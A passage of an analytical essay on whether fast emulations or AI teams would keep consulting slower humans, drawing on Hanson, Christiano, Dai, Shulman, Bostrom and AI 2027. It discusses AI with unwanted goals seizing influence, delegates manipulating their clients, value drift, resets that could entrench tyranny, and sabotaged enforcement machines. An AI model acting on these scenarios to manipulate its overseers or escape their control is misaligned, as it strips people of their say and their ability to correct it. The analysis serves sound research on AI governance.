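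Emulations have a partial remedy. Hanson estimates that they could afford to save copies of themselves every five subjective minutes, and that retiring to a slow speed would be very cheap. The team could therefore store copies of its founders from the day they made the promise, or let some of the founders run at human speed, so that they lived through one year while their colleagues lived through a thousand. These founders could testify to what the promise meant, but their successors could ignore them unless the team had given them control of something important, such as its computers.

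This leads to a second objection, that the promise may not bind the winner. As with the pledge to share profits, no court may be strong enough to enforce it. *AI 2027* describes an attempt to solve this with hardware. In its worse ending, the American and Chinese governments agree to build chips that will run only AIs with agreed goals. But both countries' AIs already have goals of their own, and the chips protect those goals instead. Locking in a commitment is safe only if its makers got it right, and a long reflection is meant to address the possibility that they got it wrong.

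Plan A relies on a weaker kind of commitment. If the agreement breaks down, the data centres built under it are supposed to be destroyed, so that neither side can use them to race ahead. This requires two sides that can watch each other, and a single winner would have no other side to watch it.

Even with two sides, the agreement may not last. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and he thinks Plan A should achieve its aims within a decade or two. A comment under the blog post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently from the scenario's modellers, puts the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at around 50%.

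Postponement also doesn't slow the pace of decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in quick succession. Its examples include new weapons of mass destruction, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings who may deserve moral consideration. An emulation project could leave the use of distant galaxies for later, but the rights of copies would come up on the first day, and the team couldn't run a workforce of copies for a year without deciding how to treat them.

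A very short window also fits poorly with a plan that puts safety first. Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year, and isn't sure a decade would be enough. If he is right, a competition lasting only a year would end before anyone had secured the conditions for reflection.

### Estimates of the window's length

Hanson estimates that the emulation era would last a year or two, based on a comparison of earlier eras. Foraging, farming and industry each grew faster than the era before, and extending the pattern gives a doubling time of less than a month. The time factories need to make their own mass in new equipment suggests a similar figure. Three past eras are a weak basis for a forecast, though. Competition could also continue after the emulation era, since Hanson expects another era to follow.

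How suddenly the era begins may depend on which technology arrives last. If cheap computers arrive last, people will see emulations coming and the change will be gradual. If good models of brain cells arrive last, the change could be abrupt and catch everyone by surprise.

For AI, forecasters usually estimate the time from full automation of an AI project's programming to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI far better than the best people at virtually all mental work. In December 2025, Lifland gave this transition a 30% chance of taking less than a year and a 60% chance of taking less than three. The model alone gave 26% and 43%, and he raised both, partly because it omits automation in the rest of the economy. In the interview published in August 2026, he put the median at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten. Competition could last longer than the transition.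 In *AI 2027*, the two governments make their deal only in 2028, after superintelligence has arrived.

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 by default, and in 2040 if the two governments act. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, contrasted a transition of "maybe a decade or so" with one of a single year. During that decade, nations would limit their economic growth to one doubling a year. Alexander's reason for a shared limit is that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would be nine times larger than China's after ten years.

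The table compares a decade under that limit with Hanson's estimate. The assumed speed-ups are 1,000 for emulations and 100 for the AIs, the figure Kokotajlo uses.

| Window | Doublings | Subjective years | Share left to a group that gives up 10% of its growth | Three-month assemblies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation era, one year | 12 | 1,000 | 30% | 4 |
| Emulation era, two years | 24 | 2,000 | 16% | 8 |
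| *AI 2040*, ten years | at most 10 | 1,000 | at least 33% | 40 |

A group that consults falls slightly less far behind over the decade than over Hanson's single year, because the decade has fewer doublings. The group also has ten times as long to consult. Slower growth therefore protects consultation better than an early finish does, but it doesn't keep the fast minds from changing, because they still live through a thousand years.

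Whether the default window for AI is nearer one year or ten depends largely on whether AI research can speed itself up without more computers. In the AI Futures Project's model, AIs get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, while useful ideas get harder to find. If AIs improve faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and the process can be over in months. Otherwise, progress fizzles out until more computing power arrives. AI research still involved people in July 2026, when Kokotajlo's median date for its full automation was the end of 2028. Lifland says that almost nobody has publicly studied how fast AIs' judgement about research improves, although the speed of the transition may depend on it more than on anything else.

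## Rivals who remain but cannot overrun a slower team

If open competition goes on for decades, a team that consults ordinary people will probably fall behind eventually. Falling behind matters only if it lets rivals take what the team has or decide its future. A team might prevent this by ensuring that an attacker would lose more than it gained, or ordinary people might have fast delegates compete for them while they decide what they want.

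### A strong defensive advantage

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could stop competition from taking the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

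A world government or strong coordination between rivals could prevent such an outcome. So could a strong defensive advantage, which needs no one else's agreement and lets a group ignore its competitors without giving up control of its future. Assadi suggests that the sea gave the Andaman islanders such an advantage. Their way of life had lost out almost everywhere else, but farming peoples could not reach the more remote islands until they had better ships.

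The islanders' protection ended when other people invented something new, and an accelerated team would face the same danger much sooner. If it stopped all work for a three-month assembly, rivals at a speed-up of 1,000 would have 250 subjective years to look for a way through its defences. The rivals would still have to build and test weapons in calendar time, but the team could hardly pause its own weapons research. Its defence work would have to continue at full speed, with ordinary people setting only the general policy.

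### How long protection lasts

Suppose an attacker must spend k times as much as a defender to win. A team and its rival start at the same size and spend the same share of their resources on fighting. As in the earlier growth model, the rival doubles every d months and the team gives up a share c of its growth rate to consult. The team is then safe for

(d / c) × log₂ k

months. The table applies this formula, which is another illustration rather than a forecast, to an economy that doubles every month.

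| Attacker must spend | 1% of growth given up | 10% given up | 50% given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 28 years | 2.8 years | 7 months |
| 20 times as much | 36 years | 3.6 years | 9 months |
| 1,000 times as much | 83 years | 8.3 years | 20 months |

Raising the advantage from tenfold to a thousandfold only triples the time. Rivals can also attack together, and five equal ones would cut the 3.6 years in the middle of the table to about 20 months. Defence that takes few resources may therefore be enough for a transition of a year or two, but it can't protect a team indefinitely unless growth stops or the resources needed for an attack keep rising.

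Deterrence depends less on relative size, because a larger rival may be able to win a war and still not want to fight it. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output might have considerable leverage over one with the other 95%. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

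This protection could fail if somebody learned to block nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power could do this, it might conquer the world with its own missiles. If every country could, nuclear threats would lose their force and a country with better conventional weapons might win, so a defensive technology shared by everyone could leave the smaller side worse off.

A protected team also needs resources that rivals can't take by peaceful means. In Shulman's example, rivals outbid the less productive lineage for its computers, which military defense could not prevent. The team would have to own its computers, land and power supply, and trust whoever enforced its ownership.

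Dependence on trade is another weakness. Hunter-gatherers on a remote island needed nothing from the mainland, but a data centre needs replacement chips, and if rivals make them, an embargo could be as effective as an invasion. A stockpile might last through a short transition, but over a longer one the team would have to make its own chips, which would be hard for a small group to do at a competitive cost.

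Rivals might also have little desire to attack. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity increases what an attacker could seize but makes people value each extra dollar less, and that the second effect is likely to be stronger. The argument is less reassuring in Hanson's emulation economy, where most minds earn little more than subsistence.

Physics may eventually favour defenders, because after tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach. A group of people could compete as hard as anyone until it was safe, then live by its own values. Assadi doubts that people would necessarily give up so much now for such a distant benefit, and thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence.

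### Delegating the competition

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who doubted that a small firm could outgrow the world's militaries, has proposed an arrangement that requires less patience. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He wants to decouple them so that the result of deliberation does not depend on who is winning the competition.

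Pausing competition until everyone had finished deliberating would keep rivals from overrunning a slower team, but the pause would have to cover any economic activity that could give someone an advantage later. Under decoupling, competition continues, but people hand it over to AI systems they can trust to earn money for them and keep them safe. Once people have decided what they want, they tell those systems how to use the gains.

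An accelerated team could play the same part. Suppose a team at a speed-up of 1,000 competes on behalf of a country's citizens while they hold an assembly and a referendum as slow as Ireland's. None of the team's work stops during the 1,500 subjective years before the result comes in, so b is zero in the affordability condition and the consultation uses up none of the lead.

This works only for decisions the team can leave open. It can buy a power station without knowing what the citizens will eventually want electricity for, but it still can't postpone deciding what rights copies have.

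The delegates must also remain trustworthy throughout. Christiano has in mind AI systems designed to do what their users want, but emulations are people with interests of their own. A team of them would be more like trustees who manage a fortune for 1,500 years on behalf of beneficiaries they rarely hear from.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Decoupling also requires that a delegate with open-ended instructions can compete as well as a rival that already knows what it wants. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the condition for this. Whatever strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size must have a similar strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it. The name comes from game theory, where one player "steals"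 a strategy by using one that was open to the other.

Christiano illustrates the assumption with an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose an AI with unwanted goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so humans should expect to keep 99% of the total. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that works for humans might both start by earning money, and the only difference would be who owned it.

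Symmetry requires groups of similar size. Some strategies, such as working mainly with people who share one's values, suit a majority better than a minority. The argument is therefore more encouraging if ordinary people and their delegates start with most of the world's resources. Christiano thinks the assumption is only approximately true but close enough to work with, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

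A team that works for slower people has to keep them alive, and a rival made of software could threaten them with an engineered plague that wouldn't directly harm the rival. The rival would also be vulnerable, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. Looking after people also costs money. If humans with 99% of resources spend only a tenth of them on long-term influence, while an AI with the other 1% spends everything, the AI's share could rise from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which a majority might partly recover by taxing those who save more.

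### Can a slow client use a fast strategy?

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected that a delegate cannot both defer to people and match a rival that doesn't defer. People may fail to see that a resource is valuable, or may not understand a subtle plan well enough to approve it. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. He could see that his opponent was getting better positions, but could stop this only by letting his own program choose every move.

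Christiano replied that the client can let the delegate choose the moves. The instruction would be closer to "gain influence that I can use later, and make sure I stay in control of it". A delegate that knew as much as its rivals would use that knowledge to decide which resources were worth having. If the client would, on reflection, expect the rivals' resources to be more useful, the delegate would go after those too.

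Dai was not satisfied, because the answer relies on the delegate's view of what people would want on reflection, which might be wrong. An accelerated team must wait for citizens again if they have to understand and approve its plans. It can keep up by acting on its own prediction of their considered wishes, but then they may be unable to tell whether it is still working for them.

Dai also suggested that the parties might not be able to postpone some decisions. When committing first gives an advantage, the best time to decide may depend on how much thinking the parties have done rather than on calendar time. Fast delegates could then pass that point long before their clients had met. Lukas Finnveden answered that most thinking would do no harm. Designing a better cooling system, for example, would teach a delegate almost nothing about the other parties to a bargain.

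### Delegates of unequal strength

Ordinary people might also get worse delegates than their rivals. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* considers a world in which everybody has a personal AI representative. Companies and governments would presumably have them too, and could pay for far more computing power. Today, someone who sues a large company may face better lawyers but can sometimes outwit them, because both sides rely on human brains. A cheap AI model might have much less chance against an expensive one.

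Equal models would not fully solve this, because a company's representatives can share information and pursue one plan, while millions of personal representatives have millions of different clients. The post concludes that such representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to preserving their power. One commenter proposed that the government give every citizen an equally capable representative and have them all debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. That could make representatives equal within one country, but it would not protect the country from a foreign rival with better ones.

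### Attacking the client's mind

Since a delegate acts on what its client wants, a rival can try to change what the client wants. Christiano lists this as a separate weakness. It also gives an advantage to anyone with a simple ideology, if people turn out to be easier to win over to one than to a complicated set of aims. Speed makes the problem worse. If a citizen exchanges messages every two days with an emulation running 1,000 times faster, the emulation has five and a half subjective years to prepare each one.

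People could avoid manipulation by talking only in tightly controlled settings. But they learn from each other and settle their differences by talking, so this would damage the deliberation it was meant to protect. Communities could deliberate separately and meet again later, though by then each might suspect the other of having prepared to manipulate it. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, but they would need a shared way to tell manipulation from honest argument. Christiano finds none of these answers fully satisfactory and doubts that deliberation can be completely decoupled from competition.

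Dai is more pessimistic. *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, suggests that a defence against persuasion by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning sound. He thinks at least one of several such problems will probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. If he is right, delegation can't replace a common pace, because people would need that pace to make their deliberation safe.

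### Bargains that shift as power shifts

Two groups that don't know which of them will end up stronger have a good reason to promise each other fair treatment. If they negotiate at human speed while their delegates compete at full speed, one may be far stronger before they have agreed on anything. If two groups start at the same size, and one doubles every month while the other grows 10% faster, the faster one will be about 3.5 times as large after 18 months. The stronger group then has less reason to offer the terms it would have accepted at the start.

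Christiano suggests remedies that he admits are strange. The groups could quickly agree not to look at the results of the competition until they had made a fuller agreement. Or they could promise to divide everything later according to a prediction of what they would have agreed without knowing who had won. More simply, emulated negotiators could complete a year of talks in under nine hours, before the balance had moved much, and leave the details to ordinary people. Stored copies of the negotiators could also finish the agreement later without knowing the result.

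Rivals who reach an agreement also need a way to enforce it. Assadi imagines two countries that agree one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly, but the stronger country might then use its 60% share to demand more. To prevent this, both could deposit large sums that they would lose by breaking the agreement, or they could build machines together to enforce it. He warns that either country might sabotage such a machine. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software to check that objects were nuclear weapons due for dismantling. The winning program looked correct to expert readers but could accept objects with very little nuclear material.

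A small group may also be able to make a threat that a larger one can't. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with 1% of the world's resources threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The agents who hold the other 99% don't want the world destroyed, so they have no equivalent threat. He is unsure how serious this problem is, but thinks it could be a big one.

### Whether competition would go on shaping values

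Even if delegates avoid manipulation and blackmail, competition may still favour some values over others. A delegate that works for 1,500 subjective years will have to copy, retrain or replace itself many times. If it cares about its clients' aims, it must check that each successor shares them. A rival that doesn't mind which successor prospers can skip the check and adopt a promising new design at once. The careful delegate can't do the same, because the check is what makes it trustworthy.

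Digital minds have some protection against this. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, that error correction could preserve a detailed record of their values, and that their operators might reset them if their goals drifted. But a reset may erase useful things the system has learned, and the operators have to notice the drift first.

How much this matters depends on how much the checks slow a delegate's growth. Under the earlier growth model, a delegate that gave up 1% of its growth to checks through five years of monthly doublings could keep a large share of the total, but one that gave up 10% would keep almost none. The clients might then deliberate undisturbed and reach full agreement, but have very little left to decide about.

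## Whether a team without rivals would go on consulting

A team without rivals could hold as many assemblies as it liked without falling behind. Whether it would hold any depends on what its members want and on whether anyone could still make them listen.

### What a team can do with slack

The best argument for freedom from rivals is that competition can force teams to accept risky changes to themselves. Shulman considers changes to emulation software that raise productivity but might also cause insanity or alter values. A group can hardly refuse them if falling behind could leave it below subsistence. Suppose each change raises output by 5% and has a 1% chance of altering the team's values. After 50 such changes, the team produces over 11 times as much, but the chance that its values are intact is about 60%. A team without rivals can refuse all 50 and lose only the extra output.

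Such a team can also start with suitable people. Shulman suggests shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that a singleton they formed would stay closer to human values. A project that wanted to consult the public could scan people with a record of asking others before acting, even when nobody could force them to ask. Those emulations would remember ordinary life, and some would have relatives among the people they consulted.

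This is a good reason to expect consultation at the start, but a weaker reason to expect it later, because the candidates earned their records while they answered to neighbours, employers and courts. The project's owners would also have to want a team that listened, and they might prefer one that obeyed them.

### Managers who had less to fear from takeovers

Managers of American companies provide some evidence of how people behave when a competitive threat recedes. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder by blocking mergers and asset sales between a buyer and its target for several years, unless the target's board had agreed beforehand.

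Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used the fact that each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. They could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers were newly protected. The data contain about 224,000 yearly observations of factories from 1976 to 1995, and a separate census covers head offices and other support offices.

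| Outcome | Average in the data | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay of production workers | $7.61 | up 1.3% |
| Pay in head offices and support offices | not reported | up about 4% |
| Factories closed or sold each year | 9% | down 2.5 percentage points |
| Factories built or bought each year | about 6.5% | down 1.9 percentage points |
| Return on capital | 21% | down 0.8 percentage points |
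| Productivity ranking within the industry | not applicable | down 1.3 percentiles |

The companies did not grow overall, although their office staff did. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager wanted a quiet life rather than a larger company. Protected managers paid their workers more and avoided the trouble of closing old factories or opening new ones.

If accelerated teams behaved like these managers, they would treat their colleagues well and neglect the public. The managers were most generous to office staff, the people they were most likely to meet, and a fast team's colleagues would be other fast minds. Consulting the public would mean asking millions of slow strangers a difficult question, which is more like closing a factory than raising a colleague's pay.

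Competition seems to limit this behaviour. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that after the laws, operating performance fell significantly in industries with little competition but not in competitive ones. A team without rivals would resemble a firm in the first group.

However, the effect of the laws is disputed. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, showed that it depends heavily on a company's existing defences, other state laws and court decisions. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, applied newer statistical methods and found little evidence of any consistent effect on companies. He thinks this makes sense because managers already had another defence, the "poison pill". If he is right, the laws gave managers little extra slack, and their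 behaviour is weak evidence of how people act when they have a great deal of slack.

Even the original estimates come from managers who still answered to boards, shareholders and courts. The estimates support a guess about which people a team with slack would favour, but they can't show how far the team would go in favouring them.

### When the team needs nothing from the public

Rulers have usually had practical reasons to listen to their subjects, because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. An accelerated team could fill all these roles itself. Shulman imagines an army, a police force and a civil service staffed by copies of the same trusted emulation, with perhaps as many copies as there are other residents.

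Such an army might also obey orders that human soldiers would resist. In another of Shulman's examples, a country can destroy its enemy but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That is a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but copies who accept deletion as routine and expect replacements may find it acceptable.

Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Michael Ross has argued that oil hinders democracy, partly because rulers who need little tax have less reason to give taxpayers a say. Critics, including Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, reply that comparing countries confuses the effects of oil with those of earlier history. When Haber and Menaldo followed the same countries over time, they did not find that reliance on oil made them more authoritarian. The tax argument is therefore plausible but contested. Oil states are also a mild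 case of independence, because their rulers still need soldiers, officials and foreign customers.

AI developers raise similar concerns. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, the first laboratory whose AI began to improve itself could get many effective years ahead, which would concentrate power. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that a pause could also concentrate power if it exempted national security. Work would move to the military, with less openness and democratic oversight, and the risk of an AI-enabled coup would grow. In both cases, what removes the leader's rivals also weakens the people who might insist on being consulted.

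In a second post at Econlib, Caplan warns that if emulations are psychologically like humans, they will probably do terrible things to the first generation of people who meet them. Ordinary people would own most of the wealth but contribute nothing to the economy, and emulations would vastly outnumber them. Within a few of their own generations, the emulations would also form a separate identity.

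Caplan's argument depends on a small risk accumulating over many generations. Suppose the chance of a violent conflict is 1% in each emulation generation of 25 subjective years. At a speed-up of 1,000, one calendar year contains 40 generations, and the chance of at least one conflict is 33%. Over a human generation of 25 calendar years, conflict is almost certain. For the risk over those 25 years to stay below 10%, the chance per emulation generation would have to be about one in 10,000.

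This calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent. A settlement that survived its first century might become harder to break, although Caplan expects the risk to rise as the two groups grow apart. Regular consultation could slow that separation by keeping them in contact. Caplan thinks employers would choose robot-like people to emulate, so ordinary people would stay in charge. But the public would then depend on the team's obedience, and consultation would continue only as long as whoever gave the team its orders wanted it.

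### Rivalry and drift inside the team

Members of a team with no outside rivals still compete with each other for computers, promotion and the right to make copies of themselves. If managers reward whoever finishes first, the members who skip consultation will gradually multiply, just as they would in a competitive firm. The team could allot computers by a fixed rule, but any department that would gain from changing the rule would have a reason to argue against it.

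Larger groups find it harder to agree. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson observes that winning systems often enforce shared values on a small scale but much less on a large one. A single brain is more unified than a species, and a firm more than a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may also diverge. Hanson also expects workers who do similar tasks to be copies of one highly trained emulation, which would make it slightly easier for them to coordinate. If all the engineers were copies of one person and all the lawyers copies of another, each profession could become a faction, and a dispute between departments would also be a dispute between two sets of copies.

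Whether the team goes on consulting also depends on how it lost its rivals. Shulman warns that competition before a singleton forms might already have produced emulations with "quite inhuman values". A project that gets far ahead through one early discovery may still have the people it started with. But if the race stays close for centuries of subjective time, the winning project will consist of whoever the competition favoured, and they may see consultation as something the losing teams did.

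Values can also drift without selection, as people learn and grow used to new circumstances. After one calendar year at a speed-up of 1,000, the team might regard the public's opinions much as people today regard those of the eleventh century. It might be right about some of them, but it would be judging its own progress, and a team whose values had got worse could feel just as confident.

### Returning copies to a saved state

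To counter drift, Shulman proposes regular resets to a saved copy with tested values, as he does for treaty inspectors. At a speed-up of 1,000, a team that reset every subjective week would replace its members every ten calendar minutes.

This could also make consultation easier to bear. Suppose the team saves a member just after she sends the public a question. When the answer arrives two days later, a copy started from that save can read it as though she had only just asked. She will not have spent five and a half years building a career on a guess about the answer, or losing interest in the people she asked.

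But reset copies also forget what the public has told them, so the team would occasionally have to save a new version that remembered it. Whoever chose that version would decide what the whole team valued. If the public had to approve each new version, the team could change only as fast as the public allowed. A team leader who made the choice could remove every copy that had begun to sympathise with the public.

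As Shulman recognises, resets can therefore sustain a tyranny as well as a liberal constitution. They would preserve a ruthless winner's values as reliably as a carefully chosen founder's. They also prevent officials from losing faith or a new generation from thinking differently, which is one way dictatorships weaken.

Hanson makes several objections in *Shulman On Superorgs*:

- **Less innovation.** Because specialised copies don't merge easily, a single emulation might have to do every job, and it may do each one much worse than a specialist.
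- **Less agile minds.** Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams. Pushing loyalty further would probably cost something elsewhere, such as mental agility.
- **Cheaper alternatives.** A copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists, including the resources it will start with and an end when it can no longer pay its way. Hanson thinks this requires much less selection for obedience than devotion to a superorganism would.
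- **Hidden values.** Values may not sit in a small file separate from the rest of a mind, so finding and removing differences could be expensive.

The objections about innovation and agility matter most when someone else can innovate faster. A team without rivals can accept slower progress, so resets are more practical for it than for the competing firms Hanson has in mind. His point about hidden values is harder to answer, because a test that missed a flaw in the saved copy would leave that flaw in every member. His contracts settle what copies owe each other and their employers, so they would protect consultation only if someone wrote it into the terms and could enforce them.

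### What waiting costs when nobody is chasing

A team may have good reasons to hurry even without rivals. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes. If a team's work could prevent those deaths but had to wait for a three-month assembly, about 15.5 million people would die in the meantime.

His paper asks when launching superintelligence would give people now alive the longest expected lives. In the simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, so their yearly risk of death, m₀, is 1/40. After a safe launch, the risk falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, m₁, which is 1/1,400. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety work reduces that probability at a continuous rate r. The best time to wait is

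t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the result is negative. With an initial risk of 20%, the formula recommends launching at once if safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. At 50% a year it is about 2.6 years, and at 90% about 1.3 years. Waiting is of little use when safety hardly improves, and a long wait is unnecessary when it improves very fast.

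The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, under the same assumptions, of how much a consultation would have to lower the chance of disaster to make up for the delay. This column adapts the model and is not in Bostrom's paper. The figures are upper limits, because the required reduction is smaller when the initial risk is high.

| Consultation | Deaths at 170,000 a day | Reduction in risk needed, at most |
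|---|---|---|
| Two-day poll | 340,000 | 0.013 percentage points |
| Three-month assembly | 15.5 million | 0.6 percentage points |
| Irish process, 18 months | 93 million | 3.6 percentage points |
| Two-day polls on all 1,200 decisions | 408 million | 15 percentage points |

One assembly could easily be worth the delay if it had a reasonable chance of catching a fatal mistake. A poll on every decision would be much harder to justify. The test also sets a high bar for short delays, because its yearly risk of 1/40 is about three times the share of the world's population that now dies each year. A delay leads to deaths only if it holds up work that would save lives, and a team could distribute a vaccine while an assembly debated who should own the moon.

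Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation counts only people now alive. For future generations, avoiding extinction would be well worth a short delay. The calculation also leaves out the value people may place on having a say, whether or not it makes them safer. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

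Outside dangers are another reason not to wait. According to Bostrom, a pause prolongs the world's exposure to existing AI systems and to other threats that more advanced AI might have helped to prevent. A leading team that stopped for an assembly would still face pandemics and wars, and it might have made them more likely if others could use what it had already released.

Waiting would harm some people more than others. Bostrom thinks that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. A team of emulations would not age and could pause itself during any delay, so it would be a poor judge of how long others should wait. That is a reason to consult those people. An assembly would need enough old and sick members to represent the people who might die before it finished deliberating.

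A team without rivals might also delay too long. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, partly because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A single dominant team has no such deadline. He suggests that people may decide "not today" each time a launch date arrives, or that each new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons to wait. Leaders who wanted to avoid trouble could always use another assembly as a respectable excuse to delay.

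### Who would correct the team's mistakes

Under competition, people can lose influence through bad judgement as well as through patience. Christiano supports decoupling deliberation from competition, but he worries about losing this check on bad judgement. He imagines someone who never thinks seriously about how to use her resources, a community whose habits of reasoning lead it to insane conclusions, and a careless person who will eventually build a dangerous AI or lose his mind. Normally, all three would lose influence to people who did better. If nothing threatened their resources, they could go on making the same mistakes indefinitely.

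A team without rivals has the same problem, and at a speed-up of 1,000 it can spend centuries of its own time on a mistake before most people have heard of it. Christiano suggests that careful deliberators should ask whether they still endorse the choices that would make them lose in open competition. Consulting the public would only partly pass this test. A team might still think it right to wait for an answer, even though waiting would make it lose a race. Ignoring a warning from people who knew better would also make it lose, and would be hard to defend.

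Consultation could replace some of the discipline that rivals provide, but only if the public's answers had consequences. Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argues that governments stay accountable because an opposition is waiting to replace them. He doubts that advisory bodies such as deliberative polls can keep governments accountable, since it is unclear why anyone would pay attention to them. But if these bodies have real power, people with more leverage can bargain instead of deliberating. His example is a stubborn juror with nothing better to do, who holds out until the others give in. An accelerated team could hold out better than any juror, because it could pause itself until everyone else was exhausted.

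Shapiro's remedy is competition between two strong parties that offer voters rival programmes. A team without outside rivals could adopt a version of this by letting ordinary people vote on which of two competing groups of its members should lead it. This would be one of the safer forms of competition that Christiano hopes to keep, since the losers would give up power but not their lives or property. It would work only if the losing group could rely on someone to remove the winners when their term ended.

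The terms would also be very long. At a speed-up of 1,000, leaders who faced a vote every four calendar years would govern for 4,000 subjective years between elections, and even a monthly vote would leave them in office for 83. If nobody is trying to overtake the team, it could shorten those terms by running more slowly. At a speed-up of ten, a monthly vote would happen every ten subjective months, but the team's medical research would also take longer to reach the people waiting for it.

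## How likely it is that any of the conditions holds

Assadi thinks three things could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between rivals, and a strong defensive advantage. These match fairly well with a large lead, a common pace, and protection from rivals. A short transition isn't on his list, but it would only make one of the three begin sooner.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

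Assadi argues that if competition always wins when all three conditions are absent, the chance of a future almost nobody would have chosen is at least the chance that all three are absent:

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't argue for particular numbers, so those in the table are only illustrations. If the conditions' chances of failing are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, multiplying them gives about a 34% chance that all three fail.

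| No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1% |

Someone who gives the three conditions equal chances would have to put each at 63% or more, given that the earlier ones had failed, to bring the chance that all three fail below 5%. Being nearly certain of just one condition would also be enough. Assadi's main point is that nobody can dismiss an unchosen future without being very confident about at least one of the three.

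The formula leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI before competition ends. If the chance of that is 20%, the 34% falls to 27%.

### Whether competition must win

Competition today does not eliminate every choice that puts a group at a disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them poorer. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi replies that modern conditions may not last. People now earn far more than they need to survive, so they can afford such choices, and technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate them at any one level.

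An emulation economy would remove the first protection almost at once, because wages would fall close to subsistence. The second might weaken too, because at a speed-up of 1,000, each monthly doubling would give selection 83 subjective years to act.

If competition determined the future in only 70% of the cases where all three conditions failed, the 34% would drop to 24%. But a world government might exist and fail to use its power. If an unchosen future still came about in 10% of the cases where some condition held, the total would rise to 30%. The premise can therefore be somewhat wrong without changing the answer much, though the answer is then an estimate rather than a minimum.

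A bigger difficulty is that Assadi's question covers the whole future, while an accelerated team may need only a few years without competitors. A one-year lead could be enough for the team but wouldn't meet any of his conditions. A world government formed in 2300 would meet one, but too late to help the first teams.

### Reasons for and against each condition

The case for an eventual world government starts from a long trend towards larger units. Single cells came first, then complex organisms, then ant colonies and wolf packs. Human bands gave way to farming towns, then to civilisations such as Rome, and then to a world economy with one or a few superpowers. A single government would be the next step. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and the trend may stop before one does. Assadi adds that a world government could last a million years and still cover only a tiny part of the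 time left to life on Earth.

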